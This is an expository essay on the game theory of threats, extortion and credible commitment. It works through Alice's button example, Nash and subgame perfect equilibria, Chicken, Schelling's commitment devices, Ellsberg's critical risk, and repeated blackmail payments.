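# Credible commitment, transparency and extortion between rational agents

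## Threats, extortion and the problem of credibility

A threat is a declared plan to harm another agent unless that agent meets a demand. Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain something when the threatener would never have considered the harm without the demand. An agent can be a person, a firm, a state or anything else that chooses actions according to its preferences. Most analysis of threats comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Philosophers have studied the related question of what makes a proposal coercive.

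Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. Once the target has refused, doing the harm will not get the demand met, so a threatener who cares only about results seems to have no reason to do it, and a target who realizes this has no reason to give in. Yet people do give in. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but most of them still paid ransoms for abducted citizens. Either those governments made a mistake or the reasoning above is incomplete.

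### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) uses the word "threat" narrowly, to mean a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the moment comes. If a landowner tells a trespasser that she will call the police, Schelling calls this a warning, since she would have every reason to call. If she says she will shoot him, that is a threat. A warning gives true information about the speaker's incentives, and it can spare both sides an outcome that neither wants. The other party may still not believe a warning, but a threat poses a more basic puzzle because the declaration may not be true at all.

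A promise is a pledge to benefit the other party if it does as asked. In *National Security Strategy*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) points out that a threat leaves its maker worse off when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. Extortion normally contains both, because "pay or I will hurt you" is useless unless it also means "pay and I will not". Schelling gives the example of a spy whom the authorities vow to hunt without limit. The vow gives him no reason to surrender if they will punish him just as harshly afterwards, so they must also promise him immunity.

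Baumann defines retaliation as one party responding to the other's harmful or uncooperative act by causing harm to both. In trade, each agent changes what it does in a way that leaves both better off than under the "default option". Extortion, in his account, is a threat to make the target worse off than the default unless it hands over resources. The definitions of trade and extortion depend heavily on the default, a notion Baumann concedes is vague.

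### What would have happened otherwise

Threats and offers have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion* describes a conditional threat as a claim that one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing, and notes that any ordinary offer also fits this description. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber in an alley or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

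To tell a threat from an offer, we need a baseline, meaning an account of how the recipient would have fared without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if the branch the recipient likes less would leave her worse off than the baseline. A robber who says he will hurt a passerby if she keeps her valuables is threatening her, because she would normally keep them and come to no harm. A travel salesman is only making an offer, because a customer who declines to buy a holiday goes without one, as she normally would.

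This works as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate, described a case where they would not. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, because the slave stands to gain, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* calls these the statistical and moral baselines. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which correctly makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to govern every case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that seems decisive. On Gorr's view, a utility that cuts off customers who do not pay would be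 coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity.

Other philosophers have revised the baseline in different ways. Alan Wertheimer compares the proposal with how the recipient ought to fare, which is often a question about rights. David Zimmerman considers a destitute man on an island whose only prospective employer offers him a pittance and has prevented anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman compares the job offer with the man's situation without that interference, and so counts it as coercive. Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's "normal course of events" shifts too easily. In his example, as reported in the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they were, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand without the proposer's own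 contribution.

A moral baseline is awkward in a theory of how rational agents behave, because two agents with different moral views will disagree about which of them is the extortionist. The definition of extortion given at the start provides a more usable test, which is whether the threatener would still have done the harm, or even thought of it, if it had been certain that no demand could succeed. The robber would have walked past, while the merchant would still have kept his goods, which takes nothing from anyone. The test also handles Kiener's example of blackmail, in which someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting a crime wrongs nobody, so there is no threat under a moral baseline applied to the act alone. Under the counterfactual test, the blackmailer is extorting if he would not have gone to the police for any other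 reason.

The test has drawbacks. Nozick's slave owner would have continued the beatings anyway, so his proposal is not extortion in this sense, however vile it is. And if a threatener came to want the harm for its own sake, its threats would become offers of relief. But the test does track a difference in the target's interests. A target of extortion would do better if everyone knew that it never gave in, since nobody would then bother to threaten it, whereas someone known never to trade would only be worse off.

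That difference matters because nothing in the payoffs distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining. Baumann says extortion has a payoff structure equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade, and *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* likewise finds little difference between extortion and a trade offer apart from the default point. Suppose a seller who would profit from any price above $60 declares that he will take $90 or call off the sale. If the buyer refuses, the seller would rather accept $70 than lose the sale, so his ultimatum has the same weakness as the extortionist's. An agent that ignored every conditional declaration that would be costly to carry out would protect itself from extortionists, but it would also lose some good deals.

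### Alice's button

Baumann gives a precise example of the credibility problem. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that makes Bob lose everything he has and costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Backward induction solves a game of this kind by starting from the last decision, working out what the agent facing it would do, and using that answer to analyze the decision before. Alice decides last. If Bob has refused, she has $9,500 if she presses and $10,000 if she does not, so she does not press. Bob can foresee this, so he knows that refusing leaves him with $10,000 and paying leaves him with $9,000, and he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she knows she would gain nothing by making the threat.

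Alice's implied promise not to press if Bob pays is more credible than her threat. Once Bob has paid, she has $11,000, and pressing would cut that to $10,500, so she has no motive to take the money and then ruin him. She might still come back and ask for more.

Favourable ratios do not make Alice's threat credible. The button would hurt Bob twenty times as much as it hurts Alice, and she stands to gain twice what pressing would cost her. Both ratios are in her favour by Baumann's rules of thumb for when extortion is feasible, but they measure how attractive a threat would be if the target believed it, and Alice cannot make Bob believe hers. Schelling rejects an old view, which he attributes to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible when the threatener can say "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." The button example supports him, because Alice decides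 by comparing what happens to her if she presses with what happens to her if she doesn't, and Bob's losses do not affect that comparison. She would not press the button even if it cost her only one dollar.

Bob does not need to be certain that Alice would press, though. A threat is credible when the target believes, with good reason, that the threatener is likely enough to carry it out that complying is the better choice. If Bob puts the probability of pressing at *p*, refusing is worth (1 − *p*) × $10,000 to him on average, and paying is worth $9,000. He does better to pay whenever *p* is above one in ten, but backward induction puts *p* at zero. In general, the threshold is the demand divided by the threatened loss, so when the demand is small relative to the harm, even a low probability is enough to make paying the better choice.

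Threats to retaliate have the same problems. Baumann gives Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and allows Bob's balance to go below zero. If Bob is certain to press his button after Alice presses hers, pressing hers costs her $2,500 in total and Bob $11,000, which gives her much more reason to hold back. But this assumes that Bob would retaliate. When he has to decide, Alice has already pressed her button, and pressing his would gain him nothing and put him $1,000 in debt. By backward induction, his counterthreat is as empty as her threat. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the counterthreat credible when it comes from an agent that only compares sums of money.

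### Two equilibria, one of them suspect

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes what an agent will do at every point where it might have to choose. A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. The table below shows the game without the strategies in which Alice presses even after Bob has paid. Each cell gives Alice's final holdings first and Bob's second.

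| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plans to press after a refusal | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice plans not to press | $11,000, $9,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. In *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, Gul (1997) credits John Nash with the general definition and with the proof that every finite game has at least one. The button game has an equilibrium in which Bob refuses and Alice does not press, because neither can gain by switching alone.

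The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Alice plans to press after a refusal and Bob pays. Against that plan, Bob keeps $9,000 by paying and nothing by refusing, so paying is his best reply. Alice's plan is also a best reply to Bob's, because when he pays she never has to carry it out. The two entries in the left-hand column, where Bob pays, are identical, so the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to prefer one of her plans to the other.

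Reinhard Selten, who shared the 1994 economics prize with Nash and John Harsanyi, found a way to rule out equilibria of this kind. As Karl-Göran Mäler explains in the *Award ceremony speech* for that prize, some Nash equilibria rest on threats or promises meant to steer other players, and these are often empty because it would not be in the player's interest to carry them out if the situation arose. Selten tested strategies at every point of the game, including those the players never reach. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies remain best replies to each other from every such point onward. The point after Bob refuses is part of the game even if he never refuses, and there Alice does worse by pressing than by not pressing. The test therefore rules out the equilibrium in which Bob pays and keeps the one in which he refuses.

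Whether to accept the verdict depends on what we mean by a strategy. If Alice makes each decision as she comes to it, her plan to press is only a false prediction of what she will do. There would be nothing wrong with the plan if she could somehow choose it once and then be unable to revisit it. Subgame perfection, applied to this game, assumes that she will revisit it.

### The argument that a device is necessary

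The reasoning about the button can be set out as a general argument.

1. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down would.
2. After a refusal the threatener chooses afresh, and picks whatever is best for it from then on.
3. The target knows this.
4. The encounter happens once, and nothing in it affects anyone's later dealings.
5. The harm is all or nothing: the threatener inflicts the whole of it in a single act, or none.

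If all five hold, a rational target refuses and the extortionist gains nothing. The usual conclusion is that a successful extortionist needs a commitment device, which is anything outside its later deliberation that prevents it from backing down or penalizes it for doing so.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the premises support. A device works by making one of the premises false. If Alice would forfeit $600 to a third party by backing down, premise 1 fails, because pressing now costs her $100 less than backing down. If a machine will press the button for her, premise 2 fails. The premises therefore imply only that at least one of them must be false for a threat to succeed. To show that a device is necessary, one would also have to show that nothing else can make any of the five false, and each can be denied on other grounds.

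Premise 1 is false if the threatener enjoys revenge enough to pay $500 for it. Schelling mentions that someone might pretend to have this motive, and adds that pretending is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. The premise also depends on the cost being more than zero. If pressing were free, Alice would be indifferent after a refusal, so pressing and not pressing would both be best replies, and the equilibrium in which Bob pays would pass Selten's test.

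Premise 2 describes one kind of reasoner. Pure causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what the act will cause. Baumann says that an agent following this theory might be unable to commit in advance to carrying out a threat, so its targets could ignore the threat. An agent with a settled disposition to do what it says it will do might be able to make credible threats, but philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can have such a disposition.

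Premise 3 requires Bob to be sure about Alice, but a one-in-ten doubt would be enough to make him pay. Premise 4 rules out onlookers and any later encounter with Bob. If there are later encounters, pressing could serve a purpose, since it may teach someone that Alice means what she says. Paying may also invite another demand.

Premise 5 matters because once all of Bob's money is gone, Alice has nothing left to ask him for. If the button destroyed only $500 at a time, Bob would still have $9,500 to protect after the first press, and a reason to reconsider. Schelling makes the same point about foreign aid. If a donor threatens to end its aid altogether, the recipient may not take the threat seriously, because carrying it out would be so painful to both sides. A threat to cut a little for each small misuse of funds is more credible, and a few early cuts can serve as lessons without doing much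 damage.

### Chicken

In the button game, only one side can make threats. In many conflicts both sides can, and the standard model for these is Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other and simultaneously choose whether to swerve or keep going. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and gets −1, while the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10.

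| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does, which gives two Nash equilibria, one favouring each driver. In a third, both choose at random. If the opponent goes straight with probability *p*, swerving yields −*p* on average and going straight yields (1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 1 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one tenth, so if each driver goes straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing strategy. On average, they crash once in a hundred encounters and each gets −0.1, a little worse than if both always swerved.

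Slantchev models an international crisis as the same game, with a crash worth −5 to each side. In the random equilibrium, each side escalates with probability one fifth, disaster occurs 4 per cent of the time, and the average payoff is −0.2. More generally, if a crash costs each side *c*, each driver goes straight with probability 1/*c* and the average payoff is −1/*c*, so a worse crash leaves both drivers better off on average when they randomise in this way. Slantchev regards the random equilibrium as the reasonable prediction for a serious crisis. The two lopsided equilibria require both sides to know already which of them will give way, which would leave little room for a crisis.

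Selten's test doesn't rule out any of the three equilibria. The drivers act simultaneously, so neither has to decide later whether to honour a plan, and all three equilibria are subgame perfect. Unlike Alice's declaration, "I am going straight" is unconditional, and if the other driver believes it and swerves, going straight is the best thing to do. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which fixes one's action, from a threat, which fixes one's reaction to what the other party does. A driver who could make the declaration binding would win, but simply saying it achieves nothing, because the other driver can say it too.

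## What a commitment device is and what it gains

A driver in Chicken can commit to going straight by speeding up until he can no longer stop. If the other driver realizes this, she has to swerve. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) uses this example to argue that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. Losing an option can help because an opponent acts on a prediction of what we will do. If the opponent sees that we cannot give way, their best reply may be the one we wanted. Someone deciding alone gains nothing by losing an option, at least if they can trust themselves to choose well.

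In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he hit on the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the first major book on game theory, but not the book. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces Schelling's 1956 article to bargaining between allies over aid and notes that Schelling applied it to nuclear strategy only later. Myerson (2009) reports in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that Harsanyi and Selten credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

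### Forfeits, delegates and burned bridges

Schelling's main example involves a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer can say that $16,000 is his limit, but this is false, and the seller may know it. He could make it true by moving his business away from the neighbourhood, which would make the house less useful to him, but then the lower price would gain him nothing. Instead, he makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 including the lost bet, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, she has to accept.

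The buyer could also send an agent. If a board of directors has authorized the agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. Delegation can also put someone with different incentives in charge. A motorist who threatens to sue over an accident may well be bluffing, but his insurance company has more reason to sue because it has other accidents to settle and a reputation to maintain.

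A party that cuts off its own retreat can no longer back down. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, tells how the Greek commander Xenophon placed his troops with their backs to an impassable ravine so that they could only stand and fight. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left its defenders a way out. Schelling explains the American garrison in West Berlin in the same way. Its seven thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but they could have died in a way that made it impossible for the United States to let the conflict end there. Some governments have tried to rule out surrender by standing order. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize in an armed attack, with or without word from the government, and to assume that any order to stop was false.

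Some of these devices work without a court or state to enforce them. Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, contrasts Schelling with Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people have reason to keep their commitments only if a strong power would make it unwise to break them. In her example, Gail wants to convince Henry that she will not harm him. She can do this by disarming herself, even though no higher authority can vouch for her.

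### How a device can fail

Schelling points out a weakness in the house bet. The third party collects nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Alice's button has the same problem. Suppose she would owe a friend $600 for backing down. Once Bob has refused, this makes pressing her better choice, but the friend gets nothing if she presses. If she pays him $100 to cancel the promise and then backs down, she ends up with $9,900 instead of $9,500, and he is $100 better off. Bob, who is about to lose $10,000, would be willing to add to the offer. If Bob can foresee this, the forfeit gives him no reason to give in.

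Schelling explains that a forfeit is usually a transfer from one person to another, so everyone can gain by renegotiating it. The forfeit binds only to the extent that renegotiating is difficult or impossible. The third party might be far away, or there might be too many third parties to negotiate with them all. Schelling also imagines firms that specialize in holding such contracts and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

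Loopholes also weaken a threat. After a threat has failed, neither side wants the harm, so both will look for a reading of the commitment that excuses the threatener from acting. A target who can see such a reading in advance will discount the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling says the Western commitment to hold West Berlin was credible because the territory had exact boundaries and Western troops stood on it. The commitment to the integrity of the whole city was vaguer, so when the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers were able to decide that they were not obliged to knock it down, as the Soviets had probably expected. Schelling therefore recommends attaching threats to visible acts, even if the resulting line is arbitrary. For example, it may be better to punish people for carrying weapons than for intending to use them.

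The target must also be able to comply. If Bob had only $800, a machine that pressed the button unless he paid $1,000 would ruin him and cost Alice $500 for nothing. He must know about the machine too, because a device he has never heard of cannot change what he does.

Targets can bind themselves too. Schelling mentions police officers who carry numbered tickets they cannot erase and write down the licence number before speaking to the driver, so the driver gains nothing by threatening them. Time locks on bank vaults protect staff in the same way. Bob could put his money where he cannot withdraw it until Alice has lost interest. But he would have to do this before she sets up her machine, because afterwards the machine will press the button even if he cannot pay.

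### How likely the punishment has to be

Few real commitment devices make punishment certain, so it matters how likely punishment must be for the victim to comply. The economist Daniel Ellsberg took up this question in a series of lectures in 1959. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the result or punish the victim.

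Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* retells one of Ellsberg's cases, in which an elderly woman passed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with money. He gave her $3,420. Suppose that the damage to the teller is 0 if he resists and she does nothing, 20 if he complies, and 100 if he resists and she throws the acid. If *p* is the probability he assigns to an attack if he resists, the expected damage from resisting is 100*p*, so he should comply if *p* is above one fifth, even if he thinks she probably wouldn't throw the acid.

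In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) uses "critical risk" to mean the probability at which someone is indifferent between two options. Bob's critical risk is the same 10 per cent threshold as before (1,000/10,000), so Alice can succeed even if Bob thinks her device has only a one in nine chance of working, or about 11 per cent.

The 10 per cent figure assumes that every dollar matters equally to Bob. Ellsberg worked with utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences between gambles and need not be proportional to money. Most people would find losing everything more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of what they have. If Bob's utility were the square root of his wealth, for example, his critical risk would be about 5 per cent.

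Ellsberg applied the critical risk to nuclear war, where it was the probability of an American attack at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. He considered a proposal to place missiles in Europe that a surprise attack could easily destroy. The missiles would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive, but they would make an American first strike more damaging, so the Soviet Union would prefer to strike first at a lower level of suspicion. The same can happen in extortion if the target has a third option besides paying and refusing. A device that makes the harm more likely gives Bob a stronger reason both to pay and to attack Alice before she can use it.

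In the blackmail lecture, Ellsberg lists four techniques for making a threat plausible enough:

1. binding oneself irrevocably;
2. putting up forfeits;
3. making the victim unsure of what it would be rational for the threatener to do;
4. appearing irrational, or actually being irrational, as he thought Hitler was.

Only irrevocable binding and forfeits are commitment devices in the strict sense, because they change what the threatener can do when the time comes, or what they would lose by backing down. Uncertainty and apparent madness change the victim's beliefs about a threatener who is still free to back down. Real madness changes how the threatener makes decisions.

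Two of Schelling's examples illustrate the difference. In the first, a man carries explosives that will obviously go off if anyone assaults him. The explosives are a commitment device, and he gains from having no control over them. In the second, from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist walks around London with one hand on a detonator, and the police leave him alone. His explosives only resemble a device, because he would have to decide to set them off. He explains that he is protected by people's belief that he would, so he depends on his character, or at least on his reputation for having it.

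### Unconditional and conditional commitments

The speeding driver's commitment is unconditional, but a threat must be conditional. If Alice's machine would press the button whatever Bob did, he would have no reason to pay. She needs a conditional commitment, a binding rule that fixes her action for each action Bob might take.

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) illustrates the difference with the following game. The row player chooses top or bottom, the column player chooses left or right, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

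| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Without commitments, the column player plays left, because left is better for it whatever the row player does. The row player's best reply is top, and each gets 2.

Suppose the column player can commit first, but only to a single column. If it commits to left, the row player chooses top and nothing changes. If it commits to right, the row player chooses bottom and the column player gets only 1. Being able to commit to a random choice, such as a coin toss, would help somewhat. If the column player commits to left with probability just under three quarters, the row player does better with bottom, and the column player gets almost 2½ on average.

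The column player gains even more from a conditional commitment. It commits to playing right if the row player plays top, and left if the row player plays bottom. The row player then gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it chooses bottom, and the column player gets 3. This is extortion in the ordinary sense, because the column player would play right only to punish the row player, and doing so would lower its own payoff by 2. The threat raises the column player's payoff by 1 and lowers the row player's by 1.

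This threat is empty by Selten's test, because if the row player acts first and chooses top, the column player's best reply is left. Harrenstein and colleagues point out that a strategy for the player who acts second is mathematically the same object as a conditional commitment, since both assign a reply to each possible first move. But the order of decisions differs. When the column player can bind itself, it decides before the row player does, even though it still acts second, and the equilibrium that Selten's test rules out becomes the one to expect.

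For two players, they give a procedure for finding the best conditional commitment:

1. Find the outcome that the committing player likes most, and have it promise to do its part in that outcome if the other player does likewise.
2. For every other action that the other player might take, choose the reply that hurts the other player most.
3. Check whether the other player could do better by taking one of those actions. If not, this is the best commitment.
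4. Otherwise, move to the committing player's next-best outcome and repeat from step 2.

In the game above, the column player's favourite outcome is bottom and left, which gives it 3. If the row player plays top, the column player's most harmful reply is to play right, which gives the row player 0. Since the row player gets 1 by playing bottom instead, the procedure stops at its first attempt.

The procedure gives Alice the threat she has been making, but with a larger demand. If she can choose the amount and her machine is certain to work, Bob will pay $9,999 to keep his last dollar. The cost of pressing doesn't matter, because a perfectly reliable threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Step 2 therefore depends only on how much each punishment hurts the other player.

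### What counts as an extortion, and who should commit first

Harrenstein and colleagues use "extortion" as a technical term for a set of commitments in which each player does as well as it can, given the commitments that others made earlier. With two players, let *f* be the first player's rule, which assigns a reply *f*(*a*) to each action *a* that the second player might take. The pair (*a*, *f*) is an extortion of order 1 if no other action would give the second player more, given the replies that *f* assigns. It is an extortion of order 2 if, in addition, no other extortion of order 1 would give the first player more. With more players, the definition adds a similar test for each player, from the last to commit to the first, and an extortion must pass them all.

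This definition covers much that nobody would call extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. The committing player would most like to be the lone defector, but no threat can achieve this, because the other player can get 1 by defecting. The next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, so the procedure stops at the rule "I will cooperate if you do, and otherwise defect". Both players gain compared with mutual defection, so the device that lets Alice rob Bob would also let two people keep a bargain.

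In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the committing player would gain by breaking its promise, because it would get 5 instead of 3. In the game in the table, it would gain by not carrying out its threat. Harrenstein and colleagues describe every conditional commitment as one promise combined with a number of threats. Schelling gives a game in which a player must bind itself to both a promise and a threat, because it would be tempted to break its word whatever the other player did.

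Committing early can be a mistake, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who commits to rock will lose to paper. If commitments can be conditional, the first player has the advantage instead, because they can commit to beating whatever the other plays. Harrenstein and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with conditional commitments, going first never leaves a player worse off than going second.

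The result fails with three players. In the counterexample, two allies have identical preferences and would each get 2 from their favorite outcome, but the third player can hold out for another outcome that gives it 2 and the allies 1 each. Once the third player holds out, one ally's choice doesn't affect its payoff, so that ally has nothing to threaten it with. The other ally can reduce the third player's payoff to 0. If the powerless ally commits first, the third player commits next and gets the outcome it wants. If the powerful ally commits first and the powerless one last, the threat works and both allies get 2. The powerless ally therefore does better by waiting and letting the ally with an effective threat commit first. The result also takes the order of commitment as given, so it doesn't cover what happens when several agents race to commit.

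### Imperfect devices

Harrenstein and colleagues assume that commitments are absolutely binding and cover every possible case. Most commitment devices don't meet both conditions. They suggest software agents as an application, since an agent that nobody can reprogram while it is running is in effect committed to its specification.

Suppose that Alice's machine has a hidden off switch, and she turns it off after Bob refuses because this saves her $500. The machine is not a commitment device, because Alice still has a choice after Bob refuses. It may still frighten Bob if he doesn't know about the switch, but then she is only bluffing. If Bob knows that some machines have switches but cannot tell which, his estimate of *p* is the share of machines that are genuine. As long as more than one in ten are genuine, a demand for $1,000 will succeed even with a fake. But the fakes reduce what owners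 of genuine machines can demand. If half the machines are fakes, nobody can extract more than $5,000 from Bob, even with a genuine machine.

A machine that works only some of the time can be better for Alice than a perfect one. A machine that works with probability *p* supports any demand below *p* × $10,000, so one that presses the button after one refusal in five is enough for a demand of $1,000. Suppose one target in twenty refuses regardless, perhaps because he misunderstood her. Punishing these targets costs Alice an average of $25 per threat with a perfect machine and $5 with the one-in-five machine, and the other targets pay either way. But she must be unable to stop the machine when it does go off. Threats that leave something to chance rely on similar arithmetic, and some of them may need no device.

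Alice has no reason to press the button once Bob has paid, but she can reset the machine and make another demand. If Bob expects to pay $1,000 five times before she stops, giving in costs him $5,000, and his critical risk rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If he expects ten demands, he gains nothing by starting to pay. He has even less reason to pay if Alice might ruin him anyway. If he thinks she will do so with probability *r* after he pays, he should pay only if the risk of refusing, *p*, is greater than 0.1 + 0.9*r*. At *r* = ½, she would have to convince him that this risk is more than 55 per cent.

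An extortionist who can't promise restraint must settle for smaller demands or build a more reliable threat. Sometimes the victim is the one who can't make a credible promise. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both want the prisoner to be able to bind himself to silence, but they may not find a way. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something that would expose him to blackmail, or commit such an act in front of his captor. The right to be sued lets businesses make promises that other people can rely on, but extortionists and their victims can't use it because no court will enforce their agreements.

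## Extortion without any commitment device

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann writes that extortion requires some degree of credible commitment to carrying out the threat. One way to test this claim is to remove binding commitment from the analysis and see whether the victim still pays. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) study a threatener who can bind herself neither to punish a victim who refuses nor to leave him alone once he has paid. They assume she can carry out the threat only once.

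### A threat that costs the threatener

Alice's button costs her $500 to press. Suppose she can now repeat her demand every month for as long as she likes. Shavell and Spier find that a threatener in this position cannot extract anything, even though having future payments to protect might seem to give her a reason to press.

The University of Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) contain a short proof that Alice's threat fails. Suppose Bob has just done what Alice threatened to punish. If she presses the button, she loses $500 and the game ends. If she does nothing, at worst Bob never pays her and she is no poorer than before. So she never presses it, and Bob never has a reason to pay. Repetition doesn't help her because pressing the button ends the relationship she hoped to profit from. Pressing it might still persuade other victims to pay, but this model has no other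 victims.

### A threat that pays the threatener

Now suppose Alice has letters whose publication would cost Bob $10,000 in lost earnings. A magazine will pay her $500 for them, so Bob believes her when she says she will sell. But if he gave her $5,000 to keep them private, the magazine would still want them, and she would have the same reason to sell. Bob foresees this, so he doesn't pay. Alice sells the letters for $500 and Bob loses $10,000, although both would have preferred that he pay her an amount in between and the letters stay private.

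With the letters, Bob can believe Alice's threat but not her promise, which is the reverse of the button case. If she could prove that she was handing over the only copy, he could buy it and the matter would end. But secrets are easy to copy, so she could demand payment again. Similarly, a country that accepts tribute keeps its army and can repeat its threat.

Spreading the payments over a fixed period doesn't help Alice. Suppose the letters will become worthless after twelve months. In the twelfth month, Alice would sell them whether or not Bob had paid, so he would pay nothing that month. She would then gain nothing by waiting past the eleventh month, so she would sell in that month, and Bob would have no reason to pay then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so Bob pays nothing and Alice sells in the first month. Shavell and Spier reach this result for any game with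 a finite number of periods.

If no month is known to be the last, Bob can buy Alice's silence one month at a time. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month, and suppose it is 99 cents. A payment of *m* every month, starting now, is worth *m* + δ*m* + δ²*m* + … = *m*/(1 − δ), or a hundred times the monthly payment. Two conditions then fix what Bob might pay:

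- Bob prefers paying to losing $10,000 as long as *m*/(1 − δ) is at most $10,000, so he will pay up to $100 a month.
- Alice decides whether to sell after collecting each payment. Waiting gives her the payments from next month onward, worth δ*m*/(1 − δ), and selling gives her $500. She waits if *m* is at least $500 × (1 − δ)/δ, or about $5.05.

Any payment between $5.05 and $100 a month can therefore be part of an equilibrium. If *b* is what Alice gains by carrying out the threat and *v* is what Bob loses, the range runs from (1 − δ)*b*/δ to (1 − δ)*v*. The range in *Schelling on bargaining* starts lower, at (1 − δ)*b*, which is $5.00 here. That would be correct if Alice had to choose between this month's payment and selling the letters. If she can take the payment and then sell them, the minimum is $5.05.

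Bob keeps paying because he expects Alice to sell if he pays too little. She would sell at once because she would expect him to pay nothing from then on, and he would have no reason to make further payments because he would expect her to sell. Each expectation makes the other correct, so the arrangement passes Selten's test without any device. But Bob paying nothing from the beginning and Alice selling immediately is also an equilibrium, and the payoffs don't determine which of the two they should expect.

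### Why instalments work when a lump sum fails

Alice keeps quiet only to get future payments from Bob, so once he has paid her a lump sum, she has no reason to stay quiet. Schelling recommends dividing up promises for a similar reason. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, whoever gives first risks being cheated. If they take turns making small contributions, neither has to risk more than one small contribution at a time. Under strict backward induction, this plan would also fail if both knew which contribution was the last.

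Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, apply the same reasoning to war. They point out that some medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual payments, and that the Mongols used the threat of war to collect modest but regular tribute from large territories. They also mention a legend in which a single payment worked because the Romans gave Attila all their gold, leaving him much less reason to conquer the city.

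How much the victim pays depends on how quickly the payments can change. In the monthly game, the two sides can divide the gains from avoiding publication in any way. Schwarz and Sonin let the victim change the rate of payment only gradually, and only the lowest rate is then possible. Suppose Bob is paying at a rate of $100 a month and lowers it to $99. Alice has threatened to sell the letters if he does this, but she would be giving up $99 a month for letters worth about $5 a month to her, so she waits. She keeps waiting as Bob lowers the rate further, until it reaches about $5. She gets no more than the magazine would have given her, and Bob keeps all the gains from their arrangement.

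Tribute can also make the aggressor stronger, so that each payment leads to a larger demand. Schwarz and Sonin show that a lasting peace is still possible if both sides value every unit of wealth equally. In one example, an aggressor that has received nothing could gain an income of 1 by going to war. Tribute increases this potential gain, so the payments have to rise, but they level off at about 1.62, where they equal what a war would yield.

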